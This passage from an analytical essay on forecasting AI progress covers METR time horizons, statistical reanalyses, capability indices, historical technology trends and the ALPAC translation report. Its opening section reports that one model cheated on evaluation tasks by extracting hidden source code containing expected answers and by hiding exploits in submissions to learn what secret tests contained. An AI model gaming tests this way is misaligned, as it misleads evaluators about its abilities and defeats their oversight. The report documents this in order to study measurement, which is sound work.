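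GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different sort of trouble in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. Its horizon depends on how one scores such attempts:

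| Scoring of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first and last values are more than four and a half doublings apart. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes a difference equal to about a year and a half of progress. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants the work done within the rules, though a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts was not neutral, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

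METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and from the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Because METR used the trend to help interpret the new data point, that point could add very little evidence about the trend itself.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

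*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites another outlet, The Information, for the claim that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The claim is third-hand, but the doubling time is close to the 113 days between the two Claude models. The doubling time and the useless evaluations came from the same update, and a reader who saw only one would have a poor idea of what Astra can do.

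### Whether ten times longer is ten times harder

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two Berkeley statisticians, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to test whether the two rises are comparable achievements.

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They used item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of test items and the ability of test-takers together, so a task counts as difficult if AI systems tend to fail it, however long it takes humans. They then fitted a curve relating this difficulty to human time, allowing it any shape as long as it never went down.

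The curve relating a task's difficulty for AI to the time it takes a person was nearly straight over most of the range, as METR assumes, but almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one, so a system needs only a small improvement to cross this whole region, and its time horizon will rise sharply when it does.

Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted the results on tasks held back from the fit better than a version of METR's method did, on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the improvement comes from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. The methods nearly agree for the strongest systems, so the finding casts doubt on the pace of progress through the flat region but has little bearing on the rise from one hour to twelve. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown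 exponentially.

They also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time. Oddly, they found that these abilities, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR may therefore have measured general ability at software tasks quite well, but attached human times to it, such as "four minutes" or "fifteen minutes", that are sometimes wrong. If so, its horizons can still be used to tell whether AI is improving.

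Outside software, the time a task takes people may barely predict whether AI succeeds at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which drew on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on tasks from the labour market and found only a weak relation. METR itself had found a low correlation for questions about videos, because even an easy question about a long film takes a person the two hours needed to watch it.

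When task length is only weakly related to success, the curve is shallow, and small changes in success rate produce large changes in the horizon. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on tasks at its predecessor's horizon from 50% to 57%. With a slope of 0.7 per doubling of task length, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.3. With a slope of 0.1, the same gain multiplies the horizon by 7, a figure that is arithmetically correct but almost uninformative.

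Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours. It could flatten again for tasks of several days, or rise much more steeply.

### An index with no human unit

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anson Ho and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a form of item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one scale, without using human completion times. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and each AI system a capability. A system's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

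An invented example shows how this can connect systems that never took the same test. System A scores 60% on an easy test, B scores 90% on the easy test and 20% on a hard one, and C scores 70% on the hard one. Each score is converted into the natural logarithm of its odds, the easy test's difficulty is set at zero, and the two tests are assumed to have equal slopes. A's capability is then 0.4 and B's is 2.2. Since B scores only 20% on the hard test, that test's difficulty must be about 3.6, which puts C at 4.4. A and C can be compared because B took both tests. Similarly, when a benchmark saturates, the scale can continue as long as some systems have taken both the old test and its replacement.

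The number 4.4 has no meaning outside the scale, so nobody can say what kind of job it corresponds to or how a person would score. An index of this kind can track AI's progress, but it can't show how far AI falls short of people unless people take the tests too. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that about five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Using it brings back human task time as the unit, along with all the difficulties of METR's measure.

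Epoch's index is broader than METR's suite, and the same model can look different on each. When Mythos seemed to break from the trend on METR's graph, Marcus pointed out that it was close to the trend on Epoch's index. A jump that appears only near the upper limit of what a software suite can measure might reflect unreliable measurement at that limit or progress specific to software.

Analysts have used such indices to examine whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It didn't find one on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no access to external tools, but only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models, too little to detect much. Developers can check answers in programming and mathematics automatically and use the results for training, so the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work.

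Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast (interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as before. The result partly depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that the public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

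Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reasons for caution: the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, growth in the years before may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR also thought the estimate could be too low, if automating more research speeds up progress further. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with the frontier. The scores of a company that is catching up can accelerate while the best available system improves at the same rate as before.

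Any claim about acceleration also assumes that a point at the top of the scale represents the same gain in capability as a point at the bottom. If a system scores 10, 20 and 30 in successive years, its progress looks steady. Squaring those scores gives 100, 400 and 900, which looks like acceleration, though the ranking is identical. Epoch's model sets the spacing of its scale by assuming a particular curve between capability and score. This assumption is reasonable, but a ratio like 1.9 depends on it.

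### Steady gains that look sudden

Scores can also jump because of how testers mark the answers. Most of METR's tasks are marked pass or fail, so a program that is nearly right gets the same score as one that is completely wrong.

Imagine a task with fifty steps, every one of which has to be right, and suppose that a mistake on one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake on the next. With each version, a model's accuracy on single steps rises by two percentage points:

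| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Number of steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 92% | 1.5% | 8 |
| 94% | 4.5% | 11 |
| 96% | 13% | 17 |
| 98% | 36% | 34 |

The left-hand column rises by the same amount each time, but a reader who saw only the middle column would see three useless models and then a breakthrough. The right-hand column is a small-scale version of a time horizon, and it doubles between the last two versions. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* cites a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues, which makes the related argument that even diminishing gains on single steps can compound into exponential growth in the length of tasks a model completes.

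Both columns are useful. A customer who needs all fifty steps has no use for the model at 92% but may pay well for the one at 98%, so the jump is real for her. A forecaster should prefer the left-hand column, because it was already improving while the completed tasks were still close to zero. Someone who sees only the sudden rise in completed tasks may infer that a new ability has appeared inside the model, but the table shows that this doesn't follow.

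The picture of random slips over many steps only partly fits METR's tasks. In its favor, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that AI agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. But random slips should make a model succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others, and models are more consistent than that. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, a model would get the same result on every attempt at a task in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure was 83%. Much of the failure must therefore come from something about the particular task that the model can't do, rather than from bad luck. Agents can also notice a mistake and go back, which the fifty-step calculation doesn't allow for.

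Graded scores can help to separate a sudden gain from one that the marking produced. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a measure of this kind, which compares how much an AI agent and a person have to spend for the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved nothing that survived checking, while the later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 managed gains of about 1% and 1.5%. A pass mark at 2% would have recorded four failures and hidden the difference. (The older models' zeros remain zeros, so on this task even a graded score doesn't reveal what they were nearly able to do.)

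### A plateau at three hours

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, February 2026) makes a forecast from two separate sources of progress. It also includes a simpler analysis, which fits a single sigmoid to the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve is steepest on 6 June 2025, so by this fit growth was already slowing when the paper was written.

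*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* plots the sigmoid's ceiling without giving its value, but readers can estimate it. A sigmoid that starts near zero reaches half its final height at its steepest point. On METR's original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July. The curve must have been at about 100 minutes at its steepest point in early June, so its ceiling is near 200 minutes.

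Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit. METR estimated its time horizon at 289 minutes, using the same task suite and method, and added the estimate to the chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. The confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone could not refute a ceiling of 200 minutes.

The next results are harder to reconcile with the curve. Opus 4.6 reached 11 hours 59 minutes, and even the lower end of its interval is 5 hours. Comparing these figures with the curve's ceiling requires some allowance, because the comparison mixes task suites and comes after the correction. The enlarged suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about 5 hours 10 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than twice that. In METR's table of adjustments for noise, the lowest figure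 for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours 9 minutes, with public tasks left out, which is level with the raised ceiling. The curve would hold only if one used this adjustment and also found reasons to discount the results for Mythos and Astra.

The curve fitted well but soon went wrong, partly because Ge and his co-authors fitted it to the horizons in minutes, whereas METR fits its line to their logarithms. Suppose a curve predicts 20 minutes for GPT-4, whose horizon was about 5, and 190 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 162. In minutes, the errors are 15 and 28. Their squares are 225 and 784, so the second error counts more than three times as much in the fit. But the first prediction is four times too high, and the second is only 17% too high. On a logarithmic scale, measured in doublings, the squared errors are 4 and 0.05, so the first counts about 75 times as much.

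A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose horizons happened to rise in roughly equal steps during 2025, like the straight middle part of a sigmoid. The fitted sigmoid missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes on average, against 18 for METR's exponential, but those few large values dominate this comparison too.

They also have the largest uncertainty in minutes. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and GPT-4's range on the original suite was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes. Both run from about half the estimate to about double it. When errors are proportional in this way, a fit to the logarithms gives each model similar weight, while a fit in minutes gives the most weight to the least certain values.

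The logarithmic line spans everything from seconds to hours, so it can fit the whole history very closely even if progress has begun to slow over the last three or four models. Ge and his co-authors were therefore right to look at recent models separately when checking for a plateau. They also say that the data alone can't rule out either curve. Similarly, METR doesn't fit a logistic curve because early growth gives very little information about the ceiling, as with the invented system X.

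The failure of the simple curve does not refute the paper's two-part forecast. That forecast puts the steepest point for reasoning at 6 June 2026 and stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July, so it would be hard to distinguish the two using measurements from before that summer. If horizons really were still doubling every 3.6 months in November, that is evidence against a plateau, but it covers only a few months and comes from a new set of tasks.

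## What the history of early technologies shows

METR's chart of time horizons covers about seven years of one technology. Aircraft, electric motors and solar panels have much longer records, and we know how their early trends turned out, so people often cite these technologies in arguments about AI.

People who argue that AI's present faults may reveal little about its future often cite aircraft. On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers' first powered flight covered 120 feet in 12 seconds into a strong headwind, or about 7 miles an hour over the ground, slow enough for a cyclist to overtake. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop across the Atlantic in about 16 hours, when the fastest liners needed more than four days. Someone who compared the aircraft of 1903 with trains and ships would have described their faults correctly but learned very little about what aircraft would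 do by 1919.

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020, the roboticist Rodney Brooks accepts the comparison with early flight but draws a less cheerful conclusion. In his version, AI researchers spent the decades after 1956 in balloons, tethered kites and gliders. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, then gave them the equivalent of an engine light and powerful enough for real flight. He compares the AI of his day to the aircraft of 1910, which only daredevils flew. He expects AI to change war, trade and ordinary life as much as aircraft did, but over many decades and through radical changes in the technology. No modern aircraft engine works like those of 1903 or even 1920, and he thinks something else will replace deep learning too.

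In this analogy, achieving human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon. A century of work on aircraft would not get anyone there, because that requires rockets, which work on different principles. This is another example of the first-step fallacy, although aircraft were extremely useful in their own right.

Brooks admits that he held these beliefs before he found the analogy. The analogy also fits his timing badly. He is uneasy about forecasts of two, three or seven decades for human-level AI, but people landed on the Moon in 1969, 66 years after the Wrights' first flight. Somebody who said in 1910 that no aircraft would ever reach the Moon was right, but other engineers were working on rockets, and they got there within a lifetime.

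Brooks answers that the Moon might have been much harder to reach. If the Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, gravity at its surface would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit. Two hundred years ago nobody knew enough to say whether chemical rockets would be powerful enough, and Brooks thinks we know as little about what human-level intelligence requires. That is a good reason to be very unsure how long human-level AI will take, but not to conclude, as he does, that it will take a long, long time.

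A commenter on the post points out another mismatch. There is little of interest between the Earth and the Moon, while partial successes in AI are useful and may teach researchers something about minds. The commenter prefers a comparison with organic chemistry, where people once believed that the molecules of living things could not be made without a vital force, but chemists made more and more of them without one.

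### Technologies that stalled

Aircraft are also an example of a trend that stopped. Alcock and Brown averaged about 120 miles an hour in 1919. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that began carrying passengers in January 1976, cruised at about 1,350. That is an elevenfold increase in 57 years, or a doubling about every 16 years. If that rate had continued, airliners in 2026 would fly at more than 11,000 miles an hour. They fly at about 550, much as they did in the 1960s. Concorde made its last commercial flight in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has carried paying passengers since.

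Concorde carried passengers faster than sound for 27 years, so no law of physics ended supersonic passenger flight. But Concorde burned a lot of fuel for each passenger, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Meanwhile, flying became much cheaper and safer, so whether aircraft stopped improving depends on the measure.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares nuclear power, a stalled technology, with solar panels. The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use in 1958, on the satellite Vanguard I. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, making it about 2,330 times cheaper. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States doubled or tripled, and for several decades expert forecasts of that cost were too low by a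 factor of about three.

In the late 1950s, an optimist could have said that solar panels and nuclear power were expensive only because they were new. This turned out to be true of solar panels but not of nuclear power.

People mostly retell the success stories, which makes the argument from history look stronger than it is. Suppose 100 new technologies all start out far worse than what they are meant to replace, and 10 eventually succeed. A reader who knows only the histories of those 10 will conclude that clumsy prototypes usually succeed, when 90% of them failed. The Wright brothers show that a technology can start poorly and become a great success, but to find out how often that happens we would also have to count the failures.

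### Electric motors and the productivity statistics

A technology can also improve for decades without having much effect on the economy. The economic historian Paul David (1990) used the dynamo, which generates electric current, as an example in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Inventors had working light bulbs by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, as History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* recounts. Yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly another two decades to reach half. David remarked that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos everywhere but would not have seen their effect in the productivity statistics.

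*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Total factor productivity is the output a business gets from a given amount of labour and capital together. Even at 1% a year, it would have grown by only about 35% in thirty years, whereas it grew by 76% in the 1920s alone.

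Factory layout caused much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. Many owners kept this arrangement and added electric motors, each turning a section of shaft for a group of machines. That saved some energy, but energy made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), which covers the change between 1880 and 1930, explains that the larger gains came once each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of near a shaft. They could use light single-storey buildings, because the walls no longer had to hold up heavy machinery, and they could shut down one department without stopping the rest.

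All this needed new factories, and it didn't pay to scrap old ones that still worked. Electricity was also expensive until large regional power stations brought the price down after about 1914. David and Wright add that mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and that real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganise. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

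National statistics can't show whether electricity helped the factories that used it, so Damron collected reports on individual factories in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, including 714 cotton mills. The share of these mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Better-run mills may have electrified first, so he followed the same mills over time to remove the effect of any lasting differences between them. Mills that electrified raised their output and productivity compared with mills that did not. But they did not start making better products or run more night shifts, which people had claimed as benefits of electricity.

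The technology worked, but many owners still didn't buy it. Mills with water power were slower to switch to electricity than mills with steam, probably because their owners had already invested in waterwheels. Corporations switched more often than partnerships and individual owners, which suggests that some owners couldn't raise the money. Being near a hydroelectric plant also made a switch more likely, but only within about 30 kilometres, because the grid hardly reached further.

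Anyone who judged electric motors by national productivity in 1900 would have greatly underestimated them. But productivity also stays flat when a technology never becomes useful, so flat productivity isn't evidence of a coming boom. Damron's comparison is more useful because its result would have been different if electric motors had been useless. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David warns that his analogy between computers and dynamos has many limitations if taken literally.

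### Progress in steps

Individual examples are limited evidence, and some researchers have collected samples of many technologies. With these they could test the common belief that a technology's performance follows a single S-curve up to a ceiling. On this view, a new technology starts out performing worse than the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead.

Sood and Tellis tested this in 2005 with 14 technologies from four markets, and most of their findings contradict it. Performance typically stayed the same for a long time and then jumped. Rival technologies could overtake each other more than once, or never. In lighting, for example, gas-discharge lamps made no progress for many years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, gas-discharge lamps improved substantially and regained the lead.

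An analyst who fitted an S-curve to gas discharge during those years would have found a convincing ceiling. Sigmoid fits to AI data can mislead in the same way, and also in the opposite direction, because a jump can look like the start of a steep climb but be followed by another long wait. However, fourteen technologies is a small sample, and part of the pattern may come from how people keep such records. A record of the best product on sale improves only when somebody launches a better one, even if laboratories make progress in between.

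### How well trends have forecast costs

The studies with the largest samples use cost, because it is the only measure that beer, transistors and gas pipelines share. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) assembled yearly data on 62 technologies, covering 10 to 39 years for each. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at a past date and comparing it with what happened.

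Two of the formulas matter most here. A generalised Moore's law has cost falling by a constant percentage every year:

cost = B · e^(−rt)

B is the starting cost, t is time in years and r is the rate of improvement. Wright's law makes cost depend on x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever produced:

cost = B · x^(−w)

Here B is the cost of the first unit, and w determines how much each doubling of production saves.

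Wright's law comes from a 1936 paper by Theodore Wright on what determines the cost of aeroplanes. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), that paper introduced the idea of measuring technological progress. Wright explained that labour costs fall as workers get used to the job and get better tools, but he looked only at the cost of making a fixed design, not at new designs. A manufacturer in 1936 could have used his curve to predict the cost of the next thousand aeroplanes, but the curve did not cover jet engines or rockets.

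Wright's law made the best forecasts in Nagy and colleagues' test, with Moore's law close behind. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. This happens because production tends to grow exponentially. Suppose total production doubles every five years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls by 20% every five years, a constant rate of decline like the one Moore's law predicts.

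Wright's law and Moore's law make different predictions when the growth rate of production changes. If production started to double only every ten years, Wright's law would predict a 20% fall in cost over the next decade, and Moore's law a 36% fall. It is similarly unclear whether AI progress depends on time or on spending, because the money going into training has grown exponentially alongside the scores.

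Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium and refined sugar were among the easiest technologies to forecast. A more flexible formula, which combined Moore's and Wright's laws, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

Forecast errors also grow quickly over longer periods. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The 2020 forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the 2030 forecast by a factor of five.

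### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how large such errors should be. They describe a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then each year

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

μ is the drift, the average yearly change. A drift of −0.10 means that the cost falls by about 10% a year. n is that year's surprise, which averages zero and has a typical size of K (its standard deviation).

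In this model, a random walk, price shocks have lasting effects. If a shortage makes solar panels 15% more expensive than the trend this year, the best forecast for next year starts from the higher price. A forecast based on a line fitted to all the data would instead have the price fall back to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

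To make a forecast, one takes the latest cost and adds the average of the last m yearly changes for each year ahead. The forecast for τ years ahead can go wrong in two ways. First, there will be τ new surprises, each with variance K², which together contribute K²τ. Second, the estimate of the drift is itself uncertain. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies any error in it by τ, so this contributes K²τ²/m. Adding the two gives

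error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With six past changes and a forecast six years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is K²(6 + 36/6), or 12K². Half of it comes from future surprises and half from not knowing the drift. The typical error is the square root of the variance, about 3.5K.

This is too optimistic because a forecaster doesn't know K and has to estimate it from the same six changes. Farmer and Lafond show that estimating K multiplies the expected squared error, measured against the estimated K, by (m−1)/(m−3). For m = 6, this factor is 5/3, which raises 12 to 20.

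Even then, the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as those Farmer and Lafond observed. Surprises tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress makes the next one likely to be fast too. To account for this, they added a parameter, θ. They chose a value of 0.63 to fit the observed errors, and it matched them well, but a weighted average over the individual technologies gives an estimate of only 0.25. The table shows how each correction changes the six-year forecast. The last column uses K = 0.15, their figure for solar panels.

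| Version of the formula | Error variance | Typical error | Cost off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 12K² | 3.5K | 1.7 |
| K estimated from the data | 20K² | 4.5K | 2.0 |
| Persistent surprises as well | 33.5K² | 5.8K | 2.4 |

(The last row is rough, because the formula with θ is an approximation that works less well when m is small.)

Whether a factor of 2.4 is a lot depends on how fast the technology improves. With a few more of Farmer and Lafond's estimates, the same calculation gives:

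| Technology | Drift per year | K | Expected fall in cost over six years | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 0.02 | 1.1-fold | Factor of 1.1 |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | 0.15 | 1.8-fold | Factor of 2.4 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 20-fold | Factor of 4 |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 150-fold | Factor of 120 |

Six years of data were enough to say with some confidence that transistors would get much cheaper, but not to say the same of solar panels, because the typical forecast error for solar panels is larger than the improvement. Using all 33 yearly changes available for solar panels, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that the panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at only about 5%.

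Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically. Across the sample, K is roughly three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, so a steeper trend isn't correspondingly safer to forecast. None of these technologies closely matches AI's time horizons. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, which on this logarithmic scale is about two and a half times the rate of DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the sample.

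Farmer and Lafond tested the model with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on only six years of data. Errors grew roughly as expected from the theory as the hindcasts reached further ahead. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. Progress over longer periods may have been slightly slower than predicted, but the evidence for this is weak.

Selection also affects these samples. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Removing them is reasonable for someone forecasting AI, which has clearly been improving. But Farmer and Lafond applied the test to each technology's whole history, so one that got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive might fail because of the later years, which a forecaster at the time couldn't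 have seen. Nagy and colleagues accepted only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of data, so an invention that failed after three years could not be included. Both studies' results are therefore likely to make trends look somewhat more reliable than they are.

Even so, this is better evidence than a story about the Wright brothers. Unlike an analogy or a shortfall at one date, it supports the sensible first guess that a trend will continue, with a wide margin of error, and gives some idea of how wide that margin should be.

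### Horsepower

All these forecasts depend on a unit that means the same thing in every year. Farmer and Lafond say that finding one is a problem throughout technology forecasting. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same amount of energy today as it was in 1960, but a modern television set does far more than an old one, and the price alone doesn't show it. Nagy and colleagues accept that no single number captures how good a technology is.

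Progress in AI's general ability is harder to measure than progress in television sets. A stopwatch and a tape measure are enough to find the speed of any aircraft ever built, but researchers keep replacing AI benchmarks with harder ones, and equal gains in score need not mean equal progress. So when someone says that AI is where aircraft were in 1910, no measurement could show whether it is more like 1905 or 1950.

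One possible solution is to measure the machine in units of what it replaces. In the 1780s James Watt was selling steam engines to mill owners who used horses, and he rated a horse at 33,000 foot-pounds of work a minute, equivalent to lifting 550 pounds one foot every second. An owner with ten horses turning a mill could see what size engine to buy. Romero and colleagues use horsepower as their model for a common scale because the same unit can describe the power a mill or a light bulb needs. They point out that many scales began as agreements of this kind, including the metre, which its inventors based on the distance from the North Pole to the equator.

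METR's time horizon resembles horsepower in that it rates AI systems by how long the tasks take the people who would otherwise do them. But Watt's horse only set the size of the unit for a physical quantity, work per minute, that engineers could measure without horses. If Watt had picked a horse half as strong, every engine's rating would have doubled, and a 20-horsepower engine would still have been twice as powerful as a 10-horsepower one. Using different people for METR's measure could change more than the size of the unit, because their times could put the tasks in a different order.

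Horsepower also measures only one of the things a horse can do. It leaves out walking to the next farm, finding food and producing a foal, none of which a steam engine could do. Mill owners didn't mind, because they only needed the engine to turn a shaft. A similar unit could work for AI on a narrow, well-defined job, such as transcribing an hour of speech, where people can agree on what counts as doing it properly. A measure of human-level general intelligence would also have to include the abilities that such a narrow unit leaves out, and nobody has a unit for that.

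## How past verdicts and forecasts about AI turned out

Many past verdicts and forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. Some people saw a machine do a job worse than a person and concluded that the effort was making no progress. Others saw a machine do something new and predicted when machines would be able to do the rest.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

By 1964, American government agencies had paid for about a decade of research on machine translation, mainly from Russian. They set up a committee, ALPAC, to find out whether the research was worth the money. Its report (ALPAC, 1966) compared machines with human translators on quality, speed and cost.

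The committee judged quality partly by a test in which people read Russian physics papers in English. Readers of raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Even with corrected output, readers were 11% slower and understood 13% less. The committee also printed samples from four programs. One translated "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets" because the Russian name literally means "little sea pigs". Another did not resolve whether some seeds came from an onion or a bow, because Russian uses the same word for both.

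The Air Force's translation system took 109 days on average to return a document, mostly because of queues, correction and production. Outside translators took 65 days plus 1.3 days for every thousand words. The system's best result was on cost, at $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $40 for the Air Force's own translators and $33 for contractors. Another government service charged $16 per thousand English words. Hutchins (2014) summarises the committee's finding as "slower, less accurate and twice as expensive", but on these figures the system was twice as expensive only when compared with the $16 service, which counted English words rather than Russian ones.

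ALPAC concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect". It thought a sudden breakthrough very unlikely but didn't rule one out. It also quoted Victor Yngve, who ran MIT's translation project. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible and economical, but thought nobody could say how soon researchers would have the necessary knowledge.

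The ALPAC report's forecast about machine translation was right for the next decade. *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), by the machine translation historian John Hutchins, agrees that the quality was poor and did not appear to justify the spending. But the verdict also helped to make itself true. By his account, it ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and made interest in the subject almost shameful. The journalist Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that "the bloom is now off the rose". Slow progress doesn't show that a problem is hard when hardly anyone is working on it.

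The funding cut can't be the whole explanation. Several American projects had lost their funding before the committee reported, others carried on into the 1970s, and work continued in Europe and Japan. For decades, none of these projects came close to translating as well as a good human translator.

The committee also looked at the trajectory, and did it badly. It printed sentences from a 1954 demonstration beside the output of 1964 and pointed out that the older ones were more readable, which makes it look as if ten years of research had gone backwards. Hutchins calls this a major flaw. The 1954 program existed only to translate a small set of chosen sentences, such as "TNT is produced from coal". The later programs had to cope with an article on space biology that nobody had prepared for them, and two of the four were still experimental. This is like comparing a score on an easy benchmark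 with a score on a hard one. (The committee did see that the early sentences were "deceptively encouraging", which is a fair warning about demonstrations.)

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had complained that researchers mistook first steps for most of the journey, went much further than the committee. In 1960 he published what he considered a proof that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible (Hutchins 1999). His best-known example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", said about a child's toy box. To translate "pen" correctly, one has to know that a playpen is big enough to hold the box and a writing pen isn't. Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to expect a machine to have all the knowledge of this kind that people have. He was right that translation needs such knowledge, but language models now pick up a great deal of it from text, a possibility his argument had not ruled out.

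### When machines caught up with translators

The date when machine translation caught up with people depends on what counts as catching up. WMT, an annual conference, has professional annotators mark the errors in translations by many systems and in at least one human translation, without assuming that the human one is correct. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reviewed its results in *REBEAL*. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation came first in five of the six language pairs they could check. In 2024, a human translation came first in none of the three pairs. English to German was the only pair in all three years. A human translation came first in 2022 and 2023, but the two human translations in 2024 came sixth and ninth out of nineteen.

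By this measure, the shortfall that ALPAC described lasted 58 years. But the comparison favours the machines, because it compares the best of a dozen or more systems with one or two human translators, who may not have been very good. Annotators found errors in 19% to 87% of the segments translated by people, depending on the language pair.

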